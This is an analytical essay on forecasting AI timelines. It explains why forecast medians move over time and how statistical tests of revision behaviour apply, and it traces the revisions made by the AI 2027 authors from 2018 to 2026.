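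The weighting keeps out-of-date forecasts from slowing changes in the median, but it makes the effective panel much smaller. Under a formula that Metaculus has used, the weight of the nth-oldest forecast is proportional to e^√n. With 2,000 forecasts, the newest 100 would carry about 69% of the weight. If publicity brought in 100 people with unusually early or late views, the community's median could move a long way without any change in the other 1,900 forecasts.

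| Panel and date of answers | What has to happen | Pooling rule | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | Average of fitted curves | 2047 |
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | Average of fitted curves | 2116 |
| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Median, assuming it happens before 2100 | 2050 |
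| LEAP superforecasters, April–May 2026 | Same | Same | 2047 |
| Metaculus users, February 2026 | One system meets four conditions | Median weighted towards recent forecasts | 2033 |

The earliest and latest of these dates are 83 years apart, partly because forecasters disagree, but also because the forecasts concern different milestones, assume different conditions and were made at different times. Even forecasts that use the same abbreviation can concern different milestones. Grace and colleagues use HLMI for "high-level machine intelligence", while the AI Futures Project uses it for "human-level machine intelligence", which counts only cognitive tasks. The median date for the latter in the project's 2025 survey was 2030, but the respondents were self-selected.

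Adding people to a panel does not remove the errors they share. If each person's error has a correlation of 0.5 with everyone else's, averaging three people reduces the typical error by 18%, and averaging three thousand reduces it by only 29%. This was quickly tested in spring 2026, when LEAP's experts and superforecasters predicted how long a software task AIs would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, as measured by the evaluation group METR. The starting point was 1.5 hours, and the two groups' median forecasts were 3.4 and 3.5 hours. Before the survey closed, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

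Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. On this record, caution is a poor reason to prefer a large panel's median to a small team's earlier one, at least for forecasts a year or two ahead. Such a short record is much weaker evidence about forecasts for the 2040s.

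## Why a central estimate moves

A forecaster's median can move from 2030 to 2032 because AI progress has slowed, because the forecaster fixed a bug, changed the question or listened to a colleague, or simply because time has passed. Readers tend to conclude that progress has slowed. A group's central estimate can also move because someone joined or left.

| Cause | How to recognise it |
|---|---|
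| New evidence about AI | The forecaster can name something that happened, or came to light, since the last forecast. |
| A corrected or rebuilt model | The new model gives a different date even with the old data. |
| A changed milestone or condition | The forecaster would still give the old date in answer to the old question. |
| Time passing without arrival | The old curve gives the new date once the elapsed part is cut off. |
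| Deference | The forecaster moved because of what someone else believes, not because of that person's reasons. |
| Changed membership | The group's old figure changes when recalculated for the new members. |

A central estimate often moves for several reasons at once, and only new evidence provides news about AI progress. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. It moved partly because of new evidence, including strong results from newly tested models, but the group had also switched to a new version of METR's measurements and reanalysed data it already had. A group can separate such causes by changing one thing at a time and publishing the new date after each change, although the size of each shift can depend on the order of the changes.

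Deferring to other people's views is hard to distinguish from responding to evidence. The same update mentions that some respected researchers at AI companies still expected AI to automate AI research soon, earlier than the group did. The group gave this a little weight, reasoning that if nobody at the companies expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt that one would arrive by then. On this argument, insiders' opinions are evidence about AI because insiders see things that outsiders don't, though the evidence is weaker if they have mostly been listening to each other.

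A forecast date can also barely move because the changes behind it cancel out. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues described their timelines as slightly shorter. The same update added two forecasting methods, a new member's forecast and an explicit assumption of no deliberate slowdown.

### Waiting without an arrival

The effect of time alone is easiest to see in the earlier lognormal example, in which the wait from 1 January 2026 has a median of five years and a σ of 1. Suppose it is now January 2028, the milestone has not arrived, and the forecaster has learned nothing else. The forecaster had given an 18% chance of arrival in those two years. That part of the curve is gone, and the forecaster scales up the remaining 82% to make 100%. If F is the original cumulative curve and s is the time already waited, the new curve is:

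F(t | no arrival by s) = (F(t) − F(s)) / (1 − F(s))

The new median is the date by which half of the remaining 82% arrives, which is where the original curve reaches 18% + 41%, or 59%. That happens at 6.3 years, in April 2032. The median has moved 15 months later without any bad news about AI. If the milestone still fails to arrive, the forecast continues like this:

| On 1 January | Median | Wait until the median | Most likely year | Chance of arrival before 2031 |
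|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | January 2031 | 5.0 years | 2027 (13%) | 50% |
| 2027 | May 2031 | 4.3 years | 2027 (13%) | 47% |
| 2028 | April 2032 | 4.3 years | 2028 (15%) | 39% |
| 2029 | May 2033 | 4.4 years | 2029 (15%) | 28% |
| 2030 | August 2034 | 4.6 years | 2030 (15%) | 15% |
| 2031 | October 2035 | 4.8 years | 2031 (14%) | 0% |
| 2036 | January 2042 | 6.0 years | 2036 (12%) | 0% |

By January 2028, the original peak in November 2027 has passed. The density curve only falls from there, so the most likely arrival time is now the present. From then on, the modal year is always the current year, while the median keeps moving later. A forecaster who says every January that the milestone is about five years away could be correctly applying one unchanged set of beliefs, though the answer can seem evasive.

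A forecaster whose median stays at January 2031 until 2028 has become more optimistic about the pace of progress. If nothing else had changed, reaching 2028 without the milestone would have cut the chance of arrival before 2031 to 39%. To bring that chance back to 50%, the forecaster needs evidence about 1.6 times as likely if the milestone arrives before 2031 as if it arrives later.

The median recedes further when the forecaster was more uncertain. With the same five-year median but a σ of 0.5, two years of waiting move the median by less than six weeks, and the peak is still ahead. With a σ of 1.5, the same wait moves the median by 3.4 years.

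Waiting can make a forecast less certain. In the example, the 80% interval widens from 16.6 years in January 2026 to 17.5 years two years later. Around New Year 2026, a reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data should reduce its uncertainty about the Automated Coder. One of the model's authors replied that it should on average, but that the group might become less confident if timelines came to look longer, because the remaining probability would be spread over more years.

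Forecasters see much more than whether the milestone has arrived. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) looked back at arguments for very fast progress that year. Had they been right, AIs might have been able to complete eight-hour software tasks with a 50% success rate by August. They could not, which counted against the very earliest dates, even though the length of task they could complete was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024.

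### When the mode and the median move by different amounts

The median moves only when probability crosses it, from late dates to early ones or the reverse. The mode moves only when the top of the density curve changes. Evidence can easily do one without the other. Here are two changes to the January 2026 forecast:

| Change | Modal year | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2027 | January 2031 | March 2034 |
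| Arrival after 2035 becomes half as likely, relative to earlier arrival | 2027 | April 2030 | June 2032 |
| Three percentage points move from 2027 to 2029 | 2029 | January 2031 | April 2034 |

In the middle row, the forecaster might have seen a result suggesting that current methods are enough, which makes a long wait for a new idea less likely. This thins the late tail without changing the shape of the peak, so the median moves nine months earlier, the mean moves 21 months earlier and the modal year does not change. In the bottom row, the forecaster might have learned that a large data centre will open late. The modal year moves from 2027 to 2029, but the median does not change because both years come before it.

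Kokotajlo's median likewise moved without his mode when it slipped to 2028 shortly before *AI 2027* came out, as Astral Codex Ten reported.

### Revisions that nobody can predict

A coherent forecaster cannot expect to change a probability in a particular direction. Let π be the probability that the milestone arrives before 2031. Then the average of tomorrow's π, over everything the forecaster thinks might happen by tomorrow, equals today's:

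E[π(t+1) | everything known at t] = π(t)

Probabilists call a quantity a martingale if its expected future value equals its current value. A forecaster's probabilities should have this property, because a forecaster who expects to be more confident next month already has grounds to be more confident now.

In the example, the probability π of arrival before 2031 starts at 50%. The milestone has an 18% chance of arriving in the first two years, which raises π to 100%, and an 82% chance of not arriving by then, which lowers π to 39%. The weighted average is 0.18 × 100% + 0.82 × 39%, or 50%.

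The rule still allows large revisions, but it limits how often they can happen. If a coherent forecaster's π is 15%, the chance that it ever reaches 30% is at most one half, since otherwise its average would be above 15%. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering), one researcher reported a revision of almost this size, from about 15% to a little under 30%, in the probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028.

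The rule is hard to apply to AI timelines because it averages over all possible histories, including those in which the milestone arrives early. Anyone reading a series of forecasts for a milestone that is still in the future is in a history where it did not arrive early. In the last column of the table of waiting times, the probability falls five times in a row, from 50% to zero, even though the forecaster made no mistake and gave that sequence a 50% chance from the start.

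The rule also requires the event to stay the same. If a group redefines the milestone or adds a condition, its old and new probabilities are for different events.

### Why medians and modes can drift

The rule applies to probabilities, and to the mean if it is finite, but not to medians. In the example, the forecaster in January 2026 sees an 82% chance that the median will have moved to April 2032 two years later. In the other 18% of cases, the milestone will have arrived by then, in April 2027 on average, and the forecast becomes the known arrival date. Averaged over all cases, the forecast date two years later is about 5.4 years from the start, four and a half months later than the original median. The forecaster therefore expects the median to slip, but should not move it today for that reason, because the milestone still has even odds of arriving by January 2031.

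The mean rises from 8.2 to 9.8 years if there is no arrival, but the average over all outcomes, including the early arrivals, is still exactly 8.2.

A forecaster can also expect their median to move earlier. The earlier forecast with two peaks had a 45% chance of arrival in 2027 to 2029, a 55% chance in the 2040s and a median of November 2040. If the forecaster will soon find out which period is right, the median will become either mid-2028 or the start of 2045. The average of these dates, weighted by their chances, is in mid-2037, so the forecaster expects the median to move more than three years earlier.

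The mode can move even more predictably than the median. Once the forecast's peak date has passed, the mode moves one day later every day until the milestone arrives or new evidence appears. Repeated revisions of the median or mode to later dates are therefore poor evidence of bias. The same is true of repeated revisions to earlier dates, though the passage of time without the milestone cannot explain those.

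### Testing whether revisions predict each other

Economists have a standard test for forecasters who are slow to change their minds. It uses "fixed-event" forecasts, in which someone repeatedly predicts the same thing, such as inflation in December 1997, as the date approaches. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, proposed that past revisions should not predict later ones. If R(t) is the change in the forecast between times t−1 and t, a simple version fits the equation:

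R(t) = α + β × R(t−1) + error

An efficient forecaster has α = 0 and β = 0. *Rational expectations and fixed-event forecasts* (Bakhshi, Kapetanios and Yates, 2003) explains why. Today's error is the sum of all the revisions still to come, so if old revisions predict new ones, they also predict the error, and the forecaster could have used them to correct it.

A positive β suggests that the forecaster is revising too slowly. If evidence justifies raising a probability from 30% to 60% at once, but the forecaster closes only a third of the remaining gap each quarter, the next three forecasts will be 40%, 46.7% and 51.1%. Each revision is two-thirds the size of the last, so β is 2/3. Chang, de Bruijn and colleagues (2013) note that economists usually read positive correlation as smoothing and negative correlation as overreaction.

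Nordhaus tested forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and found that successive revisions were positively correlated in 50 of 51 tests. In *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, Nordhaus and Durlauf examined about 1,200 revisions made from 1978 to 1982 by four major forecasters and their consensus, and concluded that the forecasters absorbed new information slowly. Results were less one-sided when Bakhshi and colleagues studied monthly inflation forecasts by around 70 British fund managers for seven Decembers. The average forecasts were mostly too high, but the evidence that revisions predicted each other was much weaker.

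Bakhshi and colleagues also warn against judging a forecaster on one event. A single late shock can leave every earlier forecast of that event wrong in the same direction, even if each was reasonable when made. The lognormal example has the same problem, since its yearly falls of 3, 8, 11, 13 and 15 percentage points look like reluctance to give up a belief only because the example follows one history in which the milestone never came.

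### Comparing movement with learning

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, start from a different consequence of the same rule. People who keep changing their minds should, on average, be becoming more certain. For a yes-or-no question, the two quantities to compare are:

- movement, m = Σ (π(t+1) − π(t))², the sum of the squared changes in probability
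- uncertainty reduction, r = π(1−π) at the start minus π(1−π) at the end

For a coherent forecaster, the expected values of m and r are equal. Over a single step, m − r equals (2π(t) − 1) × (π(t) − π(t+1)). The forecaster already knows the first factor at time t, and the second averages zero by the martingale rule, so the product also averages zero.

In the timeline example, the expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. Over the first two years, there is an 18% chance that the forecast jumps from 50% to 100%, a movement of 0.25, and an 82% chance that it falls to 39%, a movement of 0.012. The expected movement is therefore 0.055. Uncertainty starts at 0.25 and ends at either zero or 0.238, so the expected reduction is also 0.055.

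Too much movement suggests that a forecaster overreacts to news or forgets older evidence, while too little suggests that they underreact or read new evidence as support for an existing view. In the 2019 version of their paper, Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to forecasts that more than 3,000 people made about nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasters' probabilities moved about 20% more than their gain in certainty justified, and people who moved a lot on one question tended to do so on others. Prices for sports events on Betfair, a betting exchange, passed the test once the researchers removed very rapid fluctuations. An algorithm's estimates of baseball teams' chances during games moved slightly too little.

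The economists' forecasters moved too slowly and the geopolitical ones moved too much. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. This may explain the difference. An AI forecaster could plausibly overreact to each new benchmark score and underreact to a real change in the trend. Over a mixed series of revisions, the two errors could partly cancel out, and a test might detect neither.

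### Why the tests can do little with AI timelines

A forecaster who has revised an estimate six times provides five pairs of consecutive revisions, so a correlation between them has to be about 0.88 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Clements (1997), in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*, showed that pooling forecasts of several events makes the Nordhaus test more powerful, but this works best when the events are separate. Colleagues who forecast related milestones from the same evidence mostly revise their estimates together. If four such series of revisions have a pairwise correlation of 0.8, their average is about as informative as 1.2 independent series.

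Augenblick and Rabin's test also needs a lot of data. They advise using its standard form only when the total movement across all the forecasts is at least 3. A revision of ten percentage points contributes 0.01, so reaching 3 would take 300 such revisions. They also show that one erratic forecaster can fail the test on a single question, but if the probability starts at 50%, total movement must exceed about 2.07 to guarantee a significant result, which is roughly thirteen swings between 30% and 70%. No single series can fail for moving too little. In the timeline example, the expected total movement by 2031 is 0.25, but the actual total is only 0.06 if the milestone never arrives and 0.76 if it arrives in 2030.

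If a reader tracks the probability of arrival by a forecaster's old median date, which is the obvious choice, the first revision cannot count as excess movement, however badly the forecaster handled the evidence. This is because the probability starts at 50%, where the factor 2π − 1 is zero.

Published medians are an even worse substitute. Augenblick and Rabin prove that unless the possible outcomes are bounded, any sequence of expected values could come from a coherent forecaster. Movement is suspicious only if it is large relative to how uncertain the forecaster was. In the lognormal example, the arrival date has a standard deviation of 10.8 years, which is enough uncertainty to justify 13 three-year revisions of the mean.

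The records are also imprecise. When the AI Futures Project charted its members' past medians, it usually plotted a forecast that named only a year at the middle of that year. Kokotajlo's change from "end of 2029" in August 2025 to "around 2030" that November therefore appears as a six-month delay, though he may only have worded the same estimate more loosely.

A forecast can fail more quickly if something happens that it gave a very low probability. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was already speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by then. This is evidence against the model, though a group that tracks many quantities will sometimes be surprised by one of them. With twenty independent quantities, there is a 56% chance that at least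 one falls in a range to which the model gave a 4% chance.

Testing for biased updating requires repeated probability estimates for many questions with fixed wording and short deadlines. Twelve independent questions that start near 50% and then resolve would meet Augenblick and Rabin's minimum.

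## How the AI 2027 authors revised their estimates, 2018 to 2026

Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI fell from about 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022, then rose to December 2030 by January 2026. Lifland's fell from about 2060 to 2031, then rose to 2035. Both medians fell again during 2026. The two men have usually given reasons for their revisions. The move to later dates in 2025 came largely from changes to the forecasting models, while the revisions in April and November 2026 came mainly from evidence about AI. Statistical tests cannot show whether they revise their forecasts too slowly or too quickly.

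### AGI medians up to January 2026

In January 2026 Lifland compiled a history of both men's AGI medians. He had to infer some of the older figures, and others were originally for a different milestone. The symbol ≈ marks both kinds.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | ≈2070 | – | – |
| Early 2020 | ≈2050 | – | None recorded |
| November 2020 | ≈2030 | – | None recorded |
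| 2021 | 2029 | ≈2060 | None recorded |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | ≈2050 (July) | Kokotajlo: none recorded, but he had just joined OpenAI. Lifland: new evidence |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | Probably new evidence |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 | Partly deference |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 | A new model and new evidence |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Kokotajlo: a new argument. Lifland: model results |
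| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 (August) | 2033 (July) | Kokotajlo: new evidence, perhaps some deference. Lifland: corrected models and new evidence |
| November 2025 | Around 2030 | 2035 | Kokotajlo: new evidence. Lifland: a rebuilt model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | A rebuilt model |

Kokotajlo's two largest revisions are also the least certain. In 2018 he gave a 30% chance on Metaculus that machines would match human intelligence by 2040, and by early 2020 he had raised it to 40%. Lifland read these answers as medians of perhaps 2070 and 2050, but he had to guess the rest of each probability curve, so the twenty-year shift rests on a change of ten percentage points at one date. The November 2020 figure comes from a different question. Kokotajlo had given even odds that a "point of no return" would come by 2030, and that could happen before AGI.

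Lifland's figures for 2021 and 2022 were for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In 2021 he gave short timelines less weight because he thought people who worked on AI and AI safety were biased towards them. He moved his estimate ten years earlier in 2022, after he and the forecasting crowd had badly underestimated AI's progress on a mathematics benchmark and a general knowledge benchmark. He no longer remembers exactly why he moved to 2038, but GPT-4 probably contributed. He moved to 2035 at least partly because he spent time around people with shorter timelines. By December 2024, early results from his own timelines model had given earlier dates than he expected, and AIs had done better than he would have guessed on RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks.

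### Criticism and corrections in 2025

The most detailed criticism of the models behind *AI 2027* came from titotal, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum. He concentrated on the simpler of the two models, which extended the trend in the length of coding tasks that AIs can complete. He set aside the all-things-considered forecasts because the authors had explained so little about how they reached them.

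One of his objections concerned the shape of the curve. In the version of the model with accelerating growth, each doubling of the task length took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take a total of 4.5 / 0.1, or 45 months. The task length therefore becomes infinite in under four years, almost regardless of whether AIs can do one-minute or one-hour tasks at the start. With every input at its median, switching from exponential to accelerating growth moved the model's forecast for the Superhuman Coder (SC) from September 2028 to January 2027.

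Lifland apologised for not announcing his May revision of the models and pointed out that the revised versions still gave a roughly 25–40% chance that the SC would arrive by the end of 2027. Two other problems were the coding error described earlier, which made the median about nine months too early, and a graph the team had shared widely, whose curve was not an actual trajectory of the model.

In July, Lifland moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033. He cited the corrections to the forecasting model and new evidence about AI itself, a METR trial's finding of "downlift", meaning that experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them. He did not say how much each contributed to the change.

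Kokotajlo moved his estimate to the end of 2029 after a conversation in August with Greenblatt, whose view he broadly endorsed. Greenblatt thought AI was improving somewhat faster than in the past, but not fast enough for the earliest dates. By November Kokotajlo was saying "around 2030", because events were running somewhat behind the scenario.

### The December 2025 model

On 30 December the group replaced both of its old timelines models with the AI Futures Model, which put full coding automation three to five years later. The upper figure comes from comparing median-parameter runs with Lifland's inputs. The old model's date for the SC was January 2027 and the new one's was December 2031. The AI Futures Project broke the difference down:

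| Change | Approximate delay | Type of cause |
|---|---|---|
| New estimates of the inputs, mostly about task lengths | 1 year | Partly evidence (0.6 years) |
| Less help from AI on the way to the SC | 2 years | Corrected modelling |
| Slower growth in computing power and research staff | 1 year | Revised projections |
| Experiments need computing power as well as people | 1 year | New modelling |

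Only about 0.6 years of the five came from AIs improving more slowly than Lifland's old inputs implied. Even that figure uses the length of tasks that AIs complete 80% of the time, so it leaves out the strong result Claude Opus 4.5 had just achieved on the equivalent measure at 50%.

Part of the two-year item arose because the old model did not properly allow for diminishing returns. If AIs doubled the productivity of software research and kept it there, software in the model would improve twice as fast forever, although researchers usually find that the easy improvements run out. The authors had not realised they were assuming this. The rest arose because they assumed that AIs well short of an SC would already speed up research a great deal. The coding error accounts for half of this second overestimate, and the authors' choice of an optimistic formula accounts for the other half. The five-year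 comparison already includes the coding error, so its nine months should not be added again.

The new model also slowed the median path from the SC to superintelligence. In the old model, each doubling of AI's contribution to research took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, each doubling would take 1.2 times as long as the one before if better research judgement were the only source of improvement. If the first doubling took a year, five doublings would take 2.8 years under the old ratio and 7.4 years under the new one. The full model also includes growing computing power, which shortens the 7.4 years. Despite the slower median, it gave a 38% chance of a takeoff as fast as the old median.

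Kokotajlo accepted most of this, although he found it hard to believe that full coding automation was more than five years away. He thought his intuition was probably at fault, and he kept the model's median but widened the curve on both sides. He said he would shorten his timelines if AI companies' revenue at least quadrupled in 2026 or benchmark trends kept their pace, and lengthen them if revenue only doubled. He also had some private information, and wrote that he expected his next update to shorten his timelines somewhat.

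He could expect his median to move without making a mistake. But if he also expected his chance of AGI by 2030 to rise, he should already have given a higher figure in December.

In the same update, the group changed its headline milestone from the SC to the easier Automated Coder (AC), so comparing the headline dates understates how much its timelines lengthened. Lifland's median was 2030 for the SC in April 2025 and early 2032 for the AC in January 2026. If he had kept the SC as his milestone, his median would presumably have moved by more than two years.

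The revision also brought Lifland close to FutureSearch, whose median for the superhuman coder had been 2033 since the scenario came out. The agreement was partly a coincidence, because FutureSearch's forecasters had allowed for government intervention, while Lifland's estimate had moved mostly because he changed his model. By April 2026 Lifland had moved his forecast for coding automation back to 2030.

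### Shorter estimates in April 2026

The group published three updates in 2026, and each moved the dates earlier. The milestone or the conditions changed along the way:

| Update | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | AC | Late 2029 to mid-2028 | Early 2032 to mid-2030 | New evidence, reanalysed data |
| August | AC, if development goes as fast as is technically feasible | Mid-2028 to November 2027 | Mid-2030 to January 2030 | New methods, new evidence, a changed condition |
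| November | Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown | End of 2028 to 2027 | After 2028 to 2027 | New evidence |

The AI Futures Project gave four reasons for the April change. It switched to version 1.1 of METR's time-horizon measurements, which had a steeper trend. It added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also thought that an AI would need to complete tasks that take a person three years, with 80% reliability, to qualify as an AC. He reduced this to one year because Opus 4.6 impressed him.

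A simple calculation shows how much the last two could matter. Suppose AIs start from tasks of 1.5 hours, a working year has 2,000 hours and growth is exponential. Reaching tasks of three working years then takes 12 doublings, or about 66 months at the old rate and 48 at the new one. Lowering the bar to one year saves another six months, for a total of about 24. If the bar is lowered first, that change saves nine months and the faster doubling sixteen, but the total is the same apart from rounding. Kokotajlo's median moved by about 18 months, partly because his full model lets growth accelerate, which leaves fewer months to save.

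The lower bar is the hardest of the four to classify. Opus 4.6 was new evidence, but it was not a measurement of how long a task an Automated Coder must be able to do. Kokotajlo reinterpreted the scale after seeing an impressive model. A forecaster who does that and also shortens the doubling time may count some of the same evidence twice.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had passed $2.5 billion in annualised revenue nine months after its release, and Anthropic's total revenue was still growing about tenfold a year. That was well above the fourfold growth that Kokotajlo had named in December as a reason to shorten his timelines. Both men moved their medians for TED-AI and the AC about a year and a half earlier.

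### Using the scenario as a yardstick

*AI 2027* made enough dated predictions for its authors to compare the pace of actual progress with the scenario's. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that quantitative progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on track.

Progress relative to the predictions differed a great deal between measures. OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached about $20 billion, against a predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion around October 2025, four months later than predicted. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, was 74.5% in mid-2025. The scenario had it rising from 72% to 85%, so the actual gain was about a fifth of the predicted one. On METR's 80% time horizon, progress was 1.04 times as fast as a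 central trajectory of the April 2025 model, but 0.66 times as fast as the mistaken curve in the graph the team had shared.

The headline figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped the predictions into categories and averaged across the categories, which gave 58–66%. Averaging the individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they considered this a worse indicator because it gives more weight to categories with many predictions.

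A pace multiplier becomes a date by stretching the time between the scenario's publication and the milestone:

new date = start date + (scenario date − start date) / pace

The table below measures time from the beginning of April 2025. In the scenario, coding automation is roughly complete 21 months later, by January 2027. The SC arrives that March, and superintelligence follows by the end of the year.

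| Pace | Coding automated | Superhuman Coder | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | April 2028 | July 2028 | December 2029 |
| 65% | December 2027 | March 2028 | June 2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | October 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | May 2027 | July 2027 | July 2028 |
| 90% | March 2027 | May 2027 | April 2028 |

Different averages of the same February data put the pace between 58% and 84%. Across that range, the forecast date for coding automation shifts by eleven months and the date for superintelligence by seventeen. The shift is larger for superintelligence because any error in the pace has more effect on a more distant milestone.

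The formula also assumes a constant pace. By February 2026, at 65% of the scenario's pace, ten months had brought the progress that the scenario placed in its first six and a half. If progress had then sped up to match the scenario, coding automation would have come in April rather than December 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo instead expected progress to slow, because companies could not keep expanding their computing power and staff at the same rate. When they used the AI Futures Model to account for this, the takeoff ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030, compared with late 2027 to mid-2029 when they simply stretched the scenario's timeline.

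The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% came mainly from measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction, which are poor guides to what AI can do in the real world. On the measure closest to the scenario's central claim, how much AI speeds up AI research, progress was at 17% of the prediction. One of the scenario's authors replied that the leading labs' revenue had since overtaken the forecast. Revenue is fair evidence of real-world usefulness, since customers pay for what the systems do for them, but it doesn't measure the speedup in AI research. The authors explained the low research figure by saying that they had overestimated the speedup at the start of 2025, so the speedup at the end of the year was roughly what they had once thought it was at the start.

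In August the group raised its estimate to 70–90%. Some of the increase came from new data, but the group had also removed old predictions from the calculation, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, and had begun grading public and internal research speedups separately. Dropping a poor result can raise an average considerably. For example, the mean of 20%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 95% is 65%, but it rises to 76% without the lowest score. The two published figures therefore do not show by themselves that progress sped up between February and August.

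The average also doesn't cover everything the scenario got wrong. The public considered AI far less important than predicted, which was the largest numerical miss. The group also saw no sign that China had merged its AI projects, which happens by mid-2026 in the scenario.

### New methods in August 2026

By August the group was somewhat less confident in METR's time horizons. Lifland and colleagues explained that nobody knows what task length corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length does, and that people disagree about how sharply the trend will curve upwards. They added two methods, one based on programmers' speedup and one based on revenue, and preferred the first because its threshold is easier to identify.

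Several technical changes lengthened the timelines. The earlier model was built as if AI were not yet contributing to current progress, which made the forecast for the AC too early. In that model, a company also benefited from better algorithms immediately, without first training a new AI to use them. Correcting this slowed the predicted takeoff. The net effect of all the revisions was still to shorten the timelines modestly.

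The August dates are hard to compare with earlier ones because they assume no slowdown. A member who had previously allowed for a slowdown would now give an earlier date even without any news about AI. The group did not publish August medians under the old condition, so readers cannot tell how much of the change came from the new assumption.

### The November 2026 update

On 5 November METR published an investigation of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. The group responded five days later with a quick analysis. It warned that the analysis might contain modelling errors, but said these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

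METR had spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. The Chinese news report *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) gives METR's main measurements. On an index that combines many test results, Anthropic's models had gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the extra speed by October 2026, and that other factors had mattered more when the acceleration began.

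Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, which gives an AI-driven pace of about 1.7 times the historical rate. That figure would fall to 1.45 if AI caused only half the extra speed, or to 1.4 if AI caused 80% but the total were only 1.5. *前OpenAI研究员改口* notes that a published curve supports the 1.9, while Anthropic had METR redact much of the evidence on causes. The 1.7 therefore rests more on METR's judgement than the 1.9 does.

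Making all AI progress 1.7 times as fast takes more than making each researcher 1.7 times as productive. Suppose that better software normally accounts for 60% of progress and more computing power for the rest, and that quadrupling research labour only doubles the speed of software progress because experiments still need chips. For overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast, software must improve about 2.2 times as fast, which takes about 4.7 times as much effective labour.

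When the group used its model to reproduce the trend in *AI 2027*, the pace reached 1.7 in about April 2027, so reality seemed to be five months ahead of the scenario on this measure. Nine months earlier, AI's contribution to research had been one of the measures furthest behind. The comparison uses a reconstruction of the scenario, not a number in the story, and it concerns one company. Kokotajlo's August model gave such a pace less than a 4% chance, perhaps partly because it had AI capabilities rising by 15 points a year on a similar index, the rate METR measured at Anthropic before the acceleration.

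Lifland and colleagues then estimated when the SAR would arrive in several ways:

| Method | Date for the SAR | Important assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AIs' research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 | No further acceleration |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 | Reports are accurate and growth is exponential |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far its research tasks are automated | Late 2027 | No further acceleration |
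| Extend the rise in research speedup per index point | July or December 2027 | Depends on how much AI was helping a year earlier |
| Tom Davidson's simple model | Some time in 2027 | AI can keep accelerating through software alone |
| AI Futures Model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 | The model is right and its unusual runs are the true ones |

The spread of about a year and a half comes from different assumptions applied to much the same evidence. Most of the methods depend on data from Anthropic, so their rough agreement on 2027 is weaker support than six independent estimates would be. The straight-line methods leave out any further speedup from automation, so their dates could be too late. Staff may exaggerate how much AI helps them, which would make the mid-2028 date too early.

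The earliest date deserves the most caution. The group produced it by keeping the AI Futures Model unchanged and discarding every simulation in which AI was not speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. Under Kokotajlo's settings, this removes more than 96% of the simulations. But an observation that was so unlikely under the model is also a reason to doubt the model. Suppose a forecaster had been 80% confident in it and thought that a better model would have given this observation a 40% chance instead of 4%. The forecaster's confidence in the old model should then fall to 29%. The group looked for faults in the model and found several candidates, but reached no strong conclusion about what had gone wrong.

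The filtered forecast became later when the group added one more observation, its estimate that AI had been speeding up progress by 1.2 times in May. The extra speed rose from 0.2 in May to 0.7 in November, doubling about every 3.3 months. In the typical simulation that passes the November filter, it had grown even faster, so requiring a match in May as well leaves runs with slower growth.

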